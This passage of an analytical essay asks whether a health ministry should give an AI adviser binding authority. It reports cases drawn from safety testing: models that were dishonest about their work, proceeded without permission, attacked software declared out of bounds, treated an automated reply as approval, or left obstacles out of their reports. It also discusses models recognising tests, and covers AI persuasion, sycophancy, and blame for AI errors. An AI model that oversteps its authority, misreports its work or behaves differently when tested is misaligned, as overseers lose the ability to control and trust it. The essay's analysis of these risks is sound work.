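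Parliament could instead require the ministry to keep the version that built the record. In one respect this would be better than promoting a person, because a model with fixed weights does not age or grow bitter, and the ministry could test an exact copy in the new role beforehand. But patients would miss any improvements, and the bill would still change the system's instructions and tools, both of which affect what a model does.

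### A more capable model that failed its tests

A new version of an AI model can be more skilled than the last and yet behave worse. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the release in late September after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model was better than the company's earlier models at completing difficult tasks without human help. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which includes an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, reports that it was worse than its predecessor in two other areas.

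The model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also had problems with what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. It went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy. A ministry that judged versions by how much work they finished would have promoted it, putting a system that oversteps its instructions in charge of hospitals.

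The case also counts in favour of testing. OpenAI found the problems before the public did and cancelled a launch on the eve of its developer conference. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later.

### Restraint or inability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, the version before the one OpenAI shelved, carried out more unsanctioned attacks in simulations than earlier OpenAI models. In a security test where some software was out of bounds, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on that software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not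 to* (2026). AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The model still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit.

AISI's figures are rates of completed attacks, and a model can fail to complete an attack because it isn't capable enough, so they don't establish that Sol was nearly five times as well behaved. If both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent, the results would have been almost the same.

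Sol was certainly less able. AISI also built a well-defended imitation of a company network, and both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats to this result, including that no human defenders were on duty. Inability may account for part of Sol's better record, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI found that Astra also engaged in a range of unsanctioned activities more often.

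GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. I think this is the most important detail for the ministry's bill, because a grant of authority is also a standing instruction to use one's best judgement. An adviser in effect asks permission with every recommendation, and an official answers. A habit of asking first would look like restraint in the advisory record, but it might protect nobody once the answer was always to use its best judgement.

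AISI considers the main limitation of its results to be that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently. Models have also taken unauthorised actions in the real world. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July 2026 in which agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations, and an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. AISI runs its tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, so the ministry cannot use the simulations or AISI's own incident to estimate how often a fully safeguarded system would do such things.

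### The case that newer models behave better

OpenAI reached a much more favourable conclusion about the same model in its published safety assessment, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company rated GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

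OpenAI and AISI may both be right. Most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, whereas a difficult security test gives it both a reason and the tools. A model could behave better than its predecessor in ordinary work and worse in a rare situation that gives it the means and a reason to misbehave. The ministry's 1,000 recommendations were ordinary work, so they may not show how the model would behave in such a situation.

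Developers have an interest in good results, so it matters who checked this one. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) list outside alignment evaluations by AISI and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, but the simulation with 54,000 tasks was OpenAI's own. Six days after the release, the company expanded its account of the limitations, adding that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability" across settings. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor through its written reasoning than Sol was, which makes good conduct harder to confirm.

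Another OpenAI model is better evidence that skill and restraint can improve together. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber, which found the Firefox flaws, stayed within bounds 99.93 per cent of the time on a test that leaves a forbidden shortcut within reach. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which was much worse at hacking, did so 94.49 per cent of the time.

This is an impressive improvement, and it shows that more capable models don't always behave worse. But OpenAI knew about this temptation and could train against it. AISI points out that assessing a model fully also requires finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and calls this an open technical question. A model running a health budget would probably face temptations that nobody has thought to test for.

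### When a system can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes test results weaker evidence because the model may behave differently when it thinks the situation is real.

Suppose a system oversteps its authority in 2 per cent of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 900 of 1,000 tests, it will overstep in about two of the other 100, so the testers will estimate a rate of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true one. If it recognises 990, it has about an 82 per cent chance of passing all 1,000.

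Newer models appear to be getting better at recognizing evaluations. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's November 2026 finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He infers that, unless OpenAI changes course, future Astra models will always be aware of evaluations. This goes further than the finding, which compares two models and does not establish that either always notices. The increase is still worrying, because OpenAI expects that a test that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

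Awareness of being tested doesn't always make a model look better than it is. OpenAI studied models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Some of the gap may come from what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that thinks it is being tested on hacking skill might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. Models that did better on the test also tended to do better in real use.

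A test can therefore be useful for ranking models even if it gets their absolute rates wrong. A ranking helps a ministry choose between two advisers, but it is less useful for deciding on the bill, which depends on whether one system is safe enough.

The advisory record could have this problem too, even though the 1,000 decisions were real. If the system behaves differently when its instructions say that an official will decide, the record covers only its behaviour under supervision. The system may simply have learned one set of habits for drafting advice and another for carrying out tasks.

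### Is there a character behind the conduct?

People use someone's conduct in one role to predict their conduct in another because they think conduct comes from character. A treasurer who returns a lost wallet seems a little more likely to keep honest accounts. A model's record as an adviser is likewise evidence about how it would use power if training gives it something like a character. If training gives it separate habits instead, the record is evidence only about the habits that advising requires.

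Some of OpenAI's results suggest that good conduct can extend beyond the cases a model was trained on. The company tested how well GPT-6 Astra resisted attempts to trick it into giving dangerous help. Half the prompts in the fixed tests came from an automated attacker not used in training, and Astra refused at high rates. It also did better than earlier models against attackers that adapted to its answers and differed a good deal from those used in training. However, resisting a new trick is much the same task as resisting an old one, and running a ministry differs more than that from advising one.

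Other results suggest that conduct comes more from separate habits. GPT-6.1 Astra became more persistent and less honest. According to findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. If conduct came from one character, we would expect honesty and respect for limits to rise and fall together more than they did. This evidence is thin, covering only a few versions from one company, but it gives the ministry little reason to be 90 per cent sure that good conduct as an adviser carries over to power.

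### Making the record more relevant

The ministry's officials graded 1,000 recommendations as right or wrong. They could have made this record more useful by also noting how often the system admitted an obstacle, pointed out its own earlier mistake, or declined to answer a question outside its remit, since it would need these habits if given power. A system that was right 950 times and reported all its mistakes may be a better candidate for authority than one that was right 970 times and reported none.

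The system could also practise the new job without holding power. For a year, it could choose which hospitals to consider, set the deadlines and write complete decisions, while officials could still stop any decision before money moved. Its instructions should match those it would receive under the bill, to give it as few clues as possible that this is a rehearsal. Some cases should tempt it to exceed its authority. If it committed no breach in 300 such cases, the ministry could be fairly confident that the rate was below 1 per cent, because a system that overstepped 1 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of committing no breach in all 300. This estimate would hold only for temptations like those in the rehearsal, and only if the system did not realise it was in a rehearsal.

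After each update, the ministry could give the new version all the old cases. OpenAI does something similar when it has different models continue the same set of past conversations. If the new version disagreed with the old one in 15 cases out of 1,000, officials could study those 15 closely. Agreement in the other 985 would let officials credit the new version with part of the old one's record as an adviser, but the new version would have to repeat the rehearsal.

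Outside auditors should choose some of the cases, because the ministry and the developer will tend to test for faults they already know about. OpenAI gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, and these agents have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. The ministry's auditors could search in the same way for a budget, an epidemic or an election in which the system would stop behaving as it did when it was an adviser. They could then withhold binding power until the faults they found are fixed, or limit it to decisions where those faults would do little harm.

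## How persuasive AI systems shape the trust people give them

Parliament could also ask the patients, who notice things that auditors miss, such as a clinic that has stopped answering its phone. If most of them trust the ministry's system after years of living with its advice, their trust looks like evidence that the system deserves authority.

People's trust in a system is evidence that it deserves trust only to the extent that deserving systems are more likely to win it. Suppose a deserving system would win the trust of most patients 80 per cent of the time, and an undeserving one 40 per cent of the time. A health ministry that is initially 80 per cent sure its system deserves trust, and then learns from a survey that most patients trust it, can be about 89 per cent sure. But suppose the system runs a chat service for patients, and is so persuasive that it would win most patients' trust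 95 per cent of the time whether or not it deserved it. The same survey result would then leave the ministry 80 per cent sure.

The result could even count against the system. If a deserving system refused to manipulate anyone and still won a majority 80 per cent of the time, while an undeserving one used persuasion to win one 95 per cent of the time, the same survey would lower the ministry's confidence that its system was deserving to about 77 per cent.

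When ten thousand patients judge an AI system from their own hospital visits, one patient's bad luck tends to cancel out another's good luck. But if the system has talked to all of them, they may share a mistake that came from it, and surveying more people doesn't correct that.

An AI system can raise trust by giving people facts and arguments, expressing warmth, agreeing with them, or sounding confident. Facts and a confident tone mostly make it seem competent, while warmth makes it seem benevolent. Agreement can make it seem both benevolent and principled, since people tend to find their own principles acceptable. One conversation can combine all of these, so researchers have to vary them separately to find out which ones matter.

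### Winning arguments with more facts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments involving 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

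| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards they made more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

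The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

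In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So an AI can also affect what people do with their money, although a patient might be more careful when making decisions about her hospital than when giving away a few pence.

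Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations also disappeared. If parliament surveyed patients a week after they had talked to the system, it might pass a law based on opinions that would mostly be gone within a year. But a system in charge of hospitals could talk to patients every month, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

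These results come from people paid to chat with strangers. A patient's family doctor of twenty years might do better against an AI than a debating champion did.

### The cost in accuracy

An earlier and larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), examined what makes political chatbots persuasive. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' size, training, knowledge of the participant and strategy.

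Models were most persuasive when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. They moved opinions by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to the participant's moral values did worse than those given only the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Conversations were also 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, so the ministry should expect a chat service to influence patients more than a leaflet would.

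Persuasive systems needn't be large. Researchers trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, then sent that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as a much larger commercial model's.

The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features would shift opinions by 15.9 points and get about 30 per cent of its claims wrong.

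The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, more of its claims were wrong, but it did not become more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. Checking every claim would therefore make the ministry's chat service more accurate, but might not make it much less persuasive.

Accurate claims can also mislead if they are carefully selected. The ministry's system could truthfully tell a rural patient about a dozen of its 970 good recommendations without mentioning that some of the 30 bad ones concerned her hospital.

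### Sounding sure

People might also trust a machine because it always sounds certain. Schoenegger and colleagues linked part of a language model's advantage over paid human persuaders to its use of emphatic words such as "completely". But in the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, though it also hedged less. Adjusting for both differences did not reduce the AI's persuasive advantage.

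Tone therefore probably explains little of AI's success in arguing about policy. It could matter more when people are judging the adviser, because a patient who can't assess a recommendation may have to rely mostly on how sure the adviser sounds. The language model in *The Confidence Game* exaggerated its confidence when that earned it more work, but its client was a formula, so we don't know whether a person would have believed it.

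### Agreeing with everyone

Researchers call a system sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. When they gave the models 2,000 online forum posts whose readers had judged the person asking for advice to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51 per cent of the time.

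The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the AI to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who got the agreeable version felt about 25 per cent more in the right than the other group and were about 10 per cent less willing to make amends.

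They also trusted the AI more. In this experiment and another based on imaginary conflicts, agreement raised trust in the AI's capability by 6 to 8 per cent and moral trust by 6 to 9 per cent. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the qualities that made up moral trust, including "has integrity" and "has goodwill". So people saw more goodwill in a system that the researchers had instructed, before the conversation began, to take the user's side whatever the user had done.

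The increase is modest, and part of it may come from distrust of a critic rather than from flattery, because the study's other version of the AI disapproved of people's behaviour and there was no neutral version. On the other hand, these effects came from a single conversation or even a single reply.

In the third experiment, 801 people read AI-written replies, but the researchers told some of them that a person was the author. People who thought the reply came from an AI trusted it less but were influenced by it just as much. Patients who said in a survey that they had little trust in the ministry's system could therefore still be influenced by what it told them.

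The effects of agreement may grow with time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one of which lasted three weeks. By the end of the three-week study, users of a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. When people could choose between styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, rather than because its advice was better. A developer that profits from repeat use has little reason to discourage this.

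Agreement is particularly misleading when a system has to divide money between the people it agrees with. The ministry's system could tell a village patient that the countryside has been neglected for years, and a city patient that the villages already get more than their share. Both might then say that the system has goodwill, and a survey would treat their answers as independent evidence of it, although the system could not give the same money to both.

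### Sounding kind

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer positive intent. By definition, then, a warm model looks benevolent to users, whatever its aims.

They rewrote 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the results. They then tested each model before and after on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. On plain questions, the error rate of the warm versions was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages.)

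The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth, not the retraining, probably caused the warm models' worse performance. The warm models also kept nearly all their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a ministry that ran only those tests would probably not notice the problem.

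If the ministry's adviser lost as much accuracy as the average warm model, it would be right about 896 times in 1,000 instead of 970. Patients might still like it better, but it is less clear whether they would trust it more, because the warmth study tested models and did not measure users' trust. When Cheng and colleagues varied the style of replies, a friendly, human-like tone had no effect on how people judged the conflict and very little on how they rated the AI. The evidence that warmth can make a model less accurate is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increases trust, at least over one short exchange.

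### Persuading people to trust the persuader

Someone can be persuaded that rail fares should fall without coming to trust the persuader more. Both sets of experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions about policies, and the later set also measured donations. Neither set asked an AI to argue that it deserved trust or power. Cheng and colleagues measured trust in the AI, but their AI talked about the participants' quarrels and not about itself, so any trust it gained was a side effect of those conversations.

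An AI might be better or worse at arguing for itself than at arguing about other issues. People are often suspicious of a salesman who praises his own honesty, and they might be just as suspicious of a machine that asks for control of the hospitals. But in the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was bigger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4 among the better informed), and most patients know less about how developers train language models than about hospital waiting lists.

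A direct test of how persuasive AI systems affect trust would compare two systems, one with a serious fault disclosed in its documents, such as a bias against small hospitals. Researchers could randomly assign people either to read a system's documents or to discuss with the system whether it should have binding power. Suppose 60 per cent of readers trusted the sound system and 30 per cent trusted the faulty one. If both figures were 75 per cent among people who had talked to the systems, the conversations would have raised trust in both, and trust would no longer be evidence of which system was sound.

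### What surveys of trust measure

Some surveys seem to show that people would already prefer a chatbot to their politicians. In one round of a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public attitudes to AI worldwide, 58 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so, according to Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025). Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that this round had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, an average of about 15 per country, which is far too few to show what the citizens of any one country think.

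The Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* says that 58 per cent of people trust chatbots more than elected representatives, but this doesn't follow from separate ratings of the two. If the answers were yes or no, the share who trusted their chatbot but not their representatives could be anything from 30 to 58 per cent.

People also trusted chatbots more than civil servants, though less than family doctors and public research institutions, and 37 per cent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that people trusted the AI but not the companies behind it. This is worrying if Manzini and colleagues are right that an assistant can be trustworthy only when its developer is.

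People are less enthusiastic about governments using AI. *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* (Horton, 2025) reports that in a British survey of more than 2,000 adults, 40 per cent trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, and 41 per cent thought AI was dangerous and should not be used there at all. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), which covers its member countries, found that most people were sceptical, though many were neutral or didn't know. More people expected AI to improve services than expected it to be fair. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* describes a survey in Britain and Japan on a question closer to the ministry's bill. People were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

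These answers are compatible. A chatbot answers questions that its user chose to ask, and she can ignore what it tells her. Politicians, by contrast, have to make decisions that somebody will hate, such as raising taxes or closing a maternity ward, so it would be surprising if chatbots and politicians got the same score.

Even if chatbots scored highly, that would not mean people had consented to be ruled by them. People who say an adviser acts in their interests are predicting how it will behave, not promising to obey it. Family doctors scored higher than chatbots, but that does not mean patients have agreed to let their doctors set the budget. Consent would also need definite terms, such as which decisions the system would make and how people could take the power back. If legitimacy depended on consent, the 58 per cent could consent only for themselves.

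### Politicians persuade people too

A defender of the ministry's chat service could say that this makes ordinary democratic argument sound sinister. Ministers employ speechwriters, and nobody thinks a vote is worthless because a good speech changed some minds. If patients come to trust the system after it tells them relevant facts about its record, they are responding to evidence, as they should.

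Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed, and that its low cost could help small charities compete with rich opponents. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. Many voters already consult chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, in which 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of eligible voters, had used one to look for information relevant to their vote.

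But a politician's claims are usually challenged. Opponents answer the speech, journalists check it, and a candidate who promises the same hospital to two towns is likely to get caught. A system that talks privately to each patient gets no such scrutiny unless somebody arranges it. The patient also has little time to think. If she hears 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, that is about one every 23 seconds, and she spends part of that time typing.

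Good reasons for a policy are not reasons to trust whoever gives them. If an AI system proves to a patient that her village needs a scanner, she has good reason to believe it, but she has learned nothing about whether the system cares about her village.

### What if patients knew?

Baier asks whether trust would survive if each side learned what the other relies on, and her question helps separate fair persuasion from unfair persuasion. If a patient were shown how an AI system had won her trust, she would have no reason to trust it less if it had given her accurate facts, including some that counted against it. She would have a reason if it had left out its bad recommendations at her own hospital. A confident tone passes this test if the system is right about nine times in ten when it claims to be 90 per cent sure.

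Warmth is less clear-cut. Nurses learn a reassuring manner too, and patients don't usually feel cheated when they find this out. But a patient might feel cheated if she learned that training an AI system to be friendly had made it worse at medicine.

Trust won by indiscriminate agreement seems least likely to survive, because people find it hard to keep believing in an adviser's goodwill after learning that it was instructed to take everybody's side. The researchers in the live-conflict experiment measured trust before telling participants, at the end, that the AI's attitude had been assigned in advance. Asking the same questions again after the explanation would show how much of the trust depended on not knowing this.

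Actual disclosure is a less reliable guide than this suggests. People who knew that a reply came from an AI were still influenced by it, so a patient might learn how the system had won her over and continue to trust it out of habit. The system might also be persuasive enough to explain away its own methods, so someone else should explain them. A patient who had been flattered might still be right to trust the system, but parliament could not treat her trust as evidence that the system deserved it.

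The ministry could get better evidence by introducing the chat service in only half the districts, chosen at random, and asking patients in every district whether they trusted the system with hospital spending. If 70 per cent said yes where the service was running and 45 per cent said yes elsewhere, the 45 per cent would be the better guide to what people had learned from using the hospitals. Parliament would also need to know why the other 55 per cent said no.

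## Betrayal, blame and responsibility when an AI authority errs

Some of those patients may have said no because they were thinking about what happens after a bad decision. Even a system that is usually right will sometimes decide badly, and it might close the clinic that would have found a woman's cancer in time. She could complain that somebody had made a mistake. She might also want to accuse somebody of betraying her, but it isn't clear whom she could accuse.

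### What betrayal adds to disappointment

Baier held that people can be betrayed only when they depend on someone's goodwill. Cogley finds that no particular emotion distinguishes feeling betrayed from feeling disappointed, since either can involve anger, sadness or disgust. A customer whose drycleaner tears her new shirt can be as furious as a wife who has discovered an affair. But the customer is upset about her shirt, whereas the wife is upset about the rupture of an important relationship in which her husband owed her goodwill.

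A patient's relationship with a health authority is less personal than a marriage, since she has probably never met anyone who runs it. But she depends on the authority more than a customer depends on a drycleaner, because she has to accept whatever it decides about her clinic, while the customer can go to another drycleaner. That dependence seems a good reason to think the authority owes her more than competent service.

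Hinchman, in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed*, separates betrayal from disappointment more sharply. He stipulates that a person disappoints trust simply by not doing what someone trusted her to do. Whether she betrays it depends on whether she showed proper concern for the needs of the person who trusted her. Someone who keeps a promise only because another person forces her to therefore betrays trust without disappointing it. Someone who stays true to the point of a promise, but doesn't do what she promised because of unexpected circumstances, disappoints trust without betraying it.

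Suppose the ministry's system promises a village that its clinic will open on Monday evenings. When a flood makes the building unsafe, the system keeps the clinic shut and sends a nurse by boat. The villagers have no reason to feel betrayed, even though they didn't get what they were promised. In another village, the system keeps the clinic open for ten years, as the villagers expect, but only because an auditor lives there. Those villagers have cause for complaint, though they may never learn of it.

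The ministry's record is a count of disappointments. Officials graded each recommendation as right or wrong, so they counted any right answer given for a bad reason among the 970 successes and any honest failure among the 30 errors.

Hertzberg, in *On Being Trusted*, considers betrayal from the perspective of the person who is trusted. He recalls a scene from Luis Buñuel's film *Los olvidados* in which the principal of a reform school sends Pedro, a boy from a street gang, on an errand with 50 pesos. A gang member robs Pedro outside the gate despite his resistance, and Pedro is too ashamed to go back. In Hinchman's terms, Pedro disappointed the principal but doesn't seem to have betrayed him. Hertzberg is interested in why Pedro cared. If the principal had merely dropped the money, Pedro might well have pocketed it. Being trusted gave him a reason to deliver it, and he felt that reason more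 strongly because the principal had no evidence of his honesty.

Hertzberg concludes that only a human being can betray trust, and that trust is possible only where something would count as betrayal. He thinks people can hardly judge that they have betrayed someone without feeling remorse, or at least reproaching themselves. The ministry's system could write the cancer patient a moving apology, but training rewards apologies that people like, so the letter would be poor evidence of remorse. Ryan reached much the same conclusion about machines through a different argument.

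Hinchman's account leaves slightly more room for betrayal by machines, because it doesn't require ill will. A person can betray a promise by misunderstanding what keeping it involves, and a machine can misunderstand too. But in his clearest cases the trusted person has given an assurance, taking on an obligation that gives someone else a reason to rely on her. A language model can produce the sentence "Your clinic will stay open", but it is doubtful that the model takes on an obligation by doing so, especially if the developer may replace it next month. A minister who lets that sentence go out on the ministry's letterhead does take one on. She can therefore betray the villagers by letting the system send them promises that nobody intends to keep, even if the system itself can't betray them.

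### Accepting worse odds to avoid betrayal

People will accept extra danger to avoid betrayal. In *Betrayal Aversion* (2003), Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two air bags. With the first, 2 per cent of drivers in serious crashes would die. With the second, 1 per cent would die from the crash and another 0.01 per cent from the force of the air bag. The second air bag nearly halves the risk, but most people chose the first. They made similar choices about smoke alarms and vaccines. When the extra 0.01 per cent risk was unrelated to the safety device, most people preferred the safer option.

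Applying this attitude to the bill could lead to many more bad decisions. Suppose the officials would make 100 bad decisions in 1,000 and the system would make 31, one of them a deliberate betrayal of the patients it was meant to protect. A citizen who keeps the officials to avoid that betrayal accepts 69 more bad decisions overall.

She may still be more reasonable than the people who chose the worse air bag. Air bags have no motives, so we learn nothing about motives when one kills a driver. A deliberate betrayal by the system, however, would be evidence of an aim that could lead to many more betrayals, perhaps much worse ones. Her choice would be harder to defend if she knew for certain that there would be only one betrayal.

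Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser measured the same aversion with money in *Trust, Risk and Betrayal* (2004). A player could take 10 for herself and leave 10 for a partner, or she could take a risk that would end with either 15 for each of them or 8 for her and 22 for the partner. The partner chose the outcome in one version, and chance decided it in another. Each player stated the lowest probability of getting 15 at which she would take the risk.

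A player who cared only about her average winnings would need about a 29 per cent chance of receiving 15 rather than 8 (0.29 × 15 + 0.71 × 8 ≈ 10). On average, players wanted about 32 per cent when chance decided and 54 per cent when a person did. The money was the same in both versions, so they apparently disliked losing it because of someone's choice. A player otherwise indifferent to risk would ask for 54 per cent if being betrayed felt like receiving about 4 instead of 8.

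Other experiments have had the opposite result. In 2012 Detlef Fetchenhauer and David Dunning reported that when the odds were poor, people were more willing to stake money on a stranger than on a lottery with the same chance of winning. They may have felt that refusing would insult the stranger. That concern doesn't arise with a lottery, and probably few people would have it about a health ministry's software.

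There is less evidence about betrayal by machines. In *Trust in Humans and Robots*, published in 2020, Eric Schniter, Timothy Shields and Daniel Sznycer compared trust games played with people and with robots programmed to copy choices that people had made in similar situations. Players invested about as much in the robots as in the humans, but their social emotions afterwards differed. The study doesn't show what odds people would demand from an AI system, because the players never stated the minimum odds they would accept.

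If people regard a machine's failures as accidents, they may accept worse odds from it than from a person. That would make sense for an air bag but not for a system with harmful aims, because its betrayals wouldn't be accidents even if nobody felt betrayed. Researchers could repeat Bohnet and Zeckhauser's game with a language model as the partner, telling half the players that it was trained to raise its developer's income. If those players asked for better odds than the others, they would be averse to trusting a partner with opposed aims, even when that partner isn't a person.

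### Whom people blame

After something goes wrong, people have to decide how much to blame the machine, the person operating it and those who built it or put it in charge. Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues gave people descriptions of crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine, but when both had, they blamed the human more.

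Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who has little real control over an automated system but can absorb the blame for its mistakes, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. An official who signs 50 of an AI system's recommendations in a morning might be blamed for a mistake she had two minutes to find.

People blame AI systems as well. In 2021, Gabriel Lima, Nina Grgić-Hlača and Meeyoung Cha asked people about bail decisions that either a human or an AI system had made or advised on. Participants assigned similar amounts of blame to both and expected both to justify their decisions, but they thought the humans had more responsibility for the task and for what happened afterwards.

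People who delegate a decision to a machine may be held less responsible for it. In a laboratory experiment that Till Feier, Jan Gogoll and Matthias Uhl published in 2022, decision-makers could avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than by delegating to another person. Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found in 2023 that discrimination by an algorithm caused less moral outrage than the same discrimination by a human, because people thought the algorithm was less prejudiced. People were also less likely to hold the company legally liable for the algorithm's discrimination.

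These experiments used very different tasks, but their results may be compatible. People may blame the person nearest to a machine's mistake and partly excuse the person who decided to use the machine. If so, the ministry's bill would remove the official who now gets blamed and leave a minister who is well placed to avoid blame. A minister who wanted to close an unpopular maternity ward would then have a reason to prefer that the system make the decision.

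### How blame can run out

Some philosophers think that with a sophisticated enough machine, there may be nobody left who deserves the blame. Andreas Matthias named this the responsibility gap in a 2004 article. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. What a learning system does depends partly on what it has learned, which neither its maker nor its operator can fully control or predict.
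3. When that learning leads to harm, the maker and the operator may therefore fail to meet the conditions for blame.
4. The machine isn't a proper target for blame either.
5. So it may be that nobody deserves the blame.

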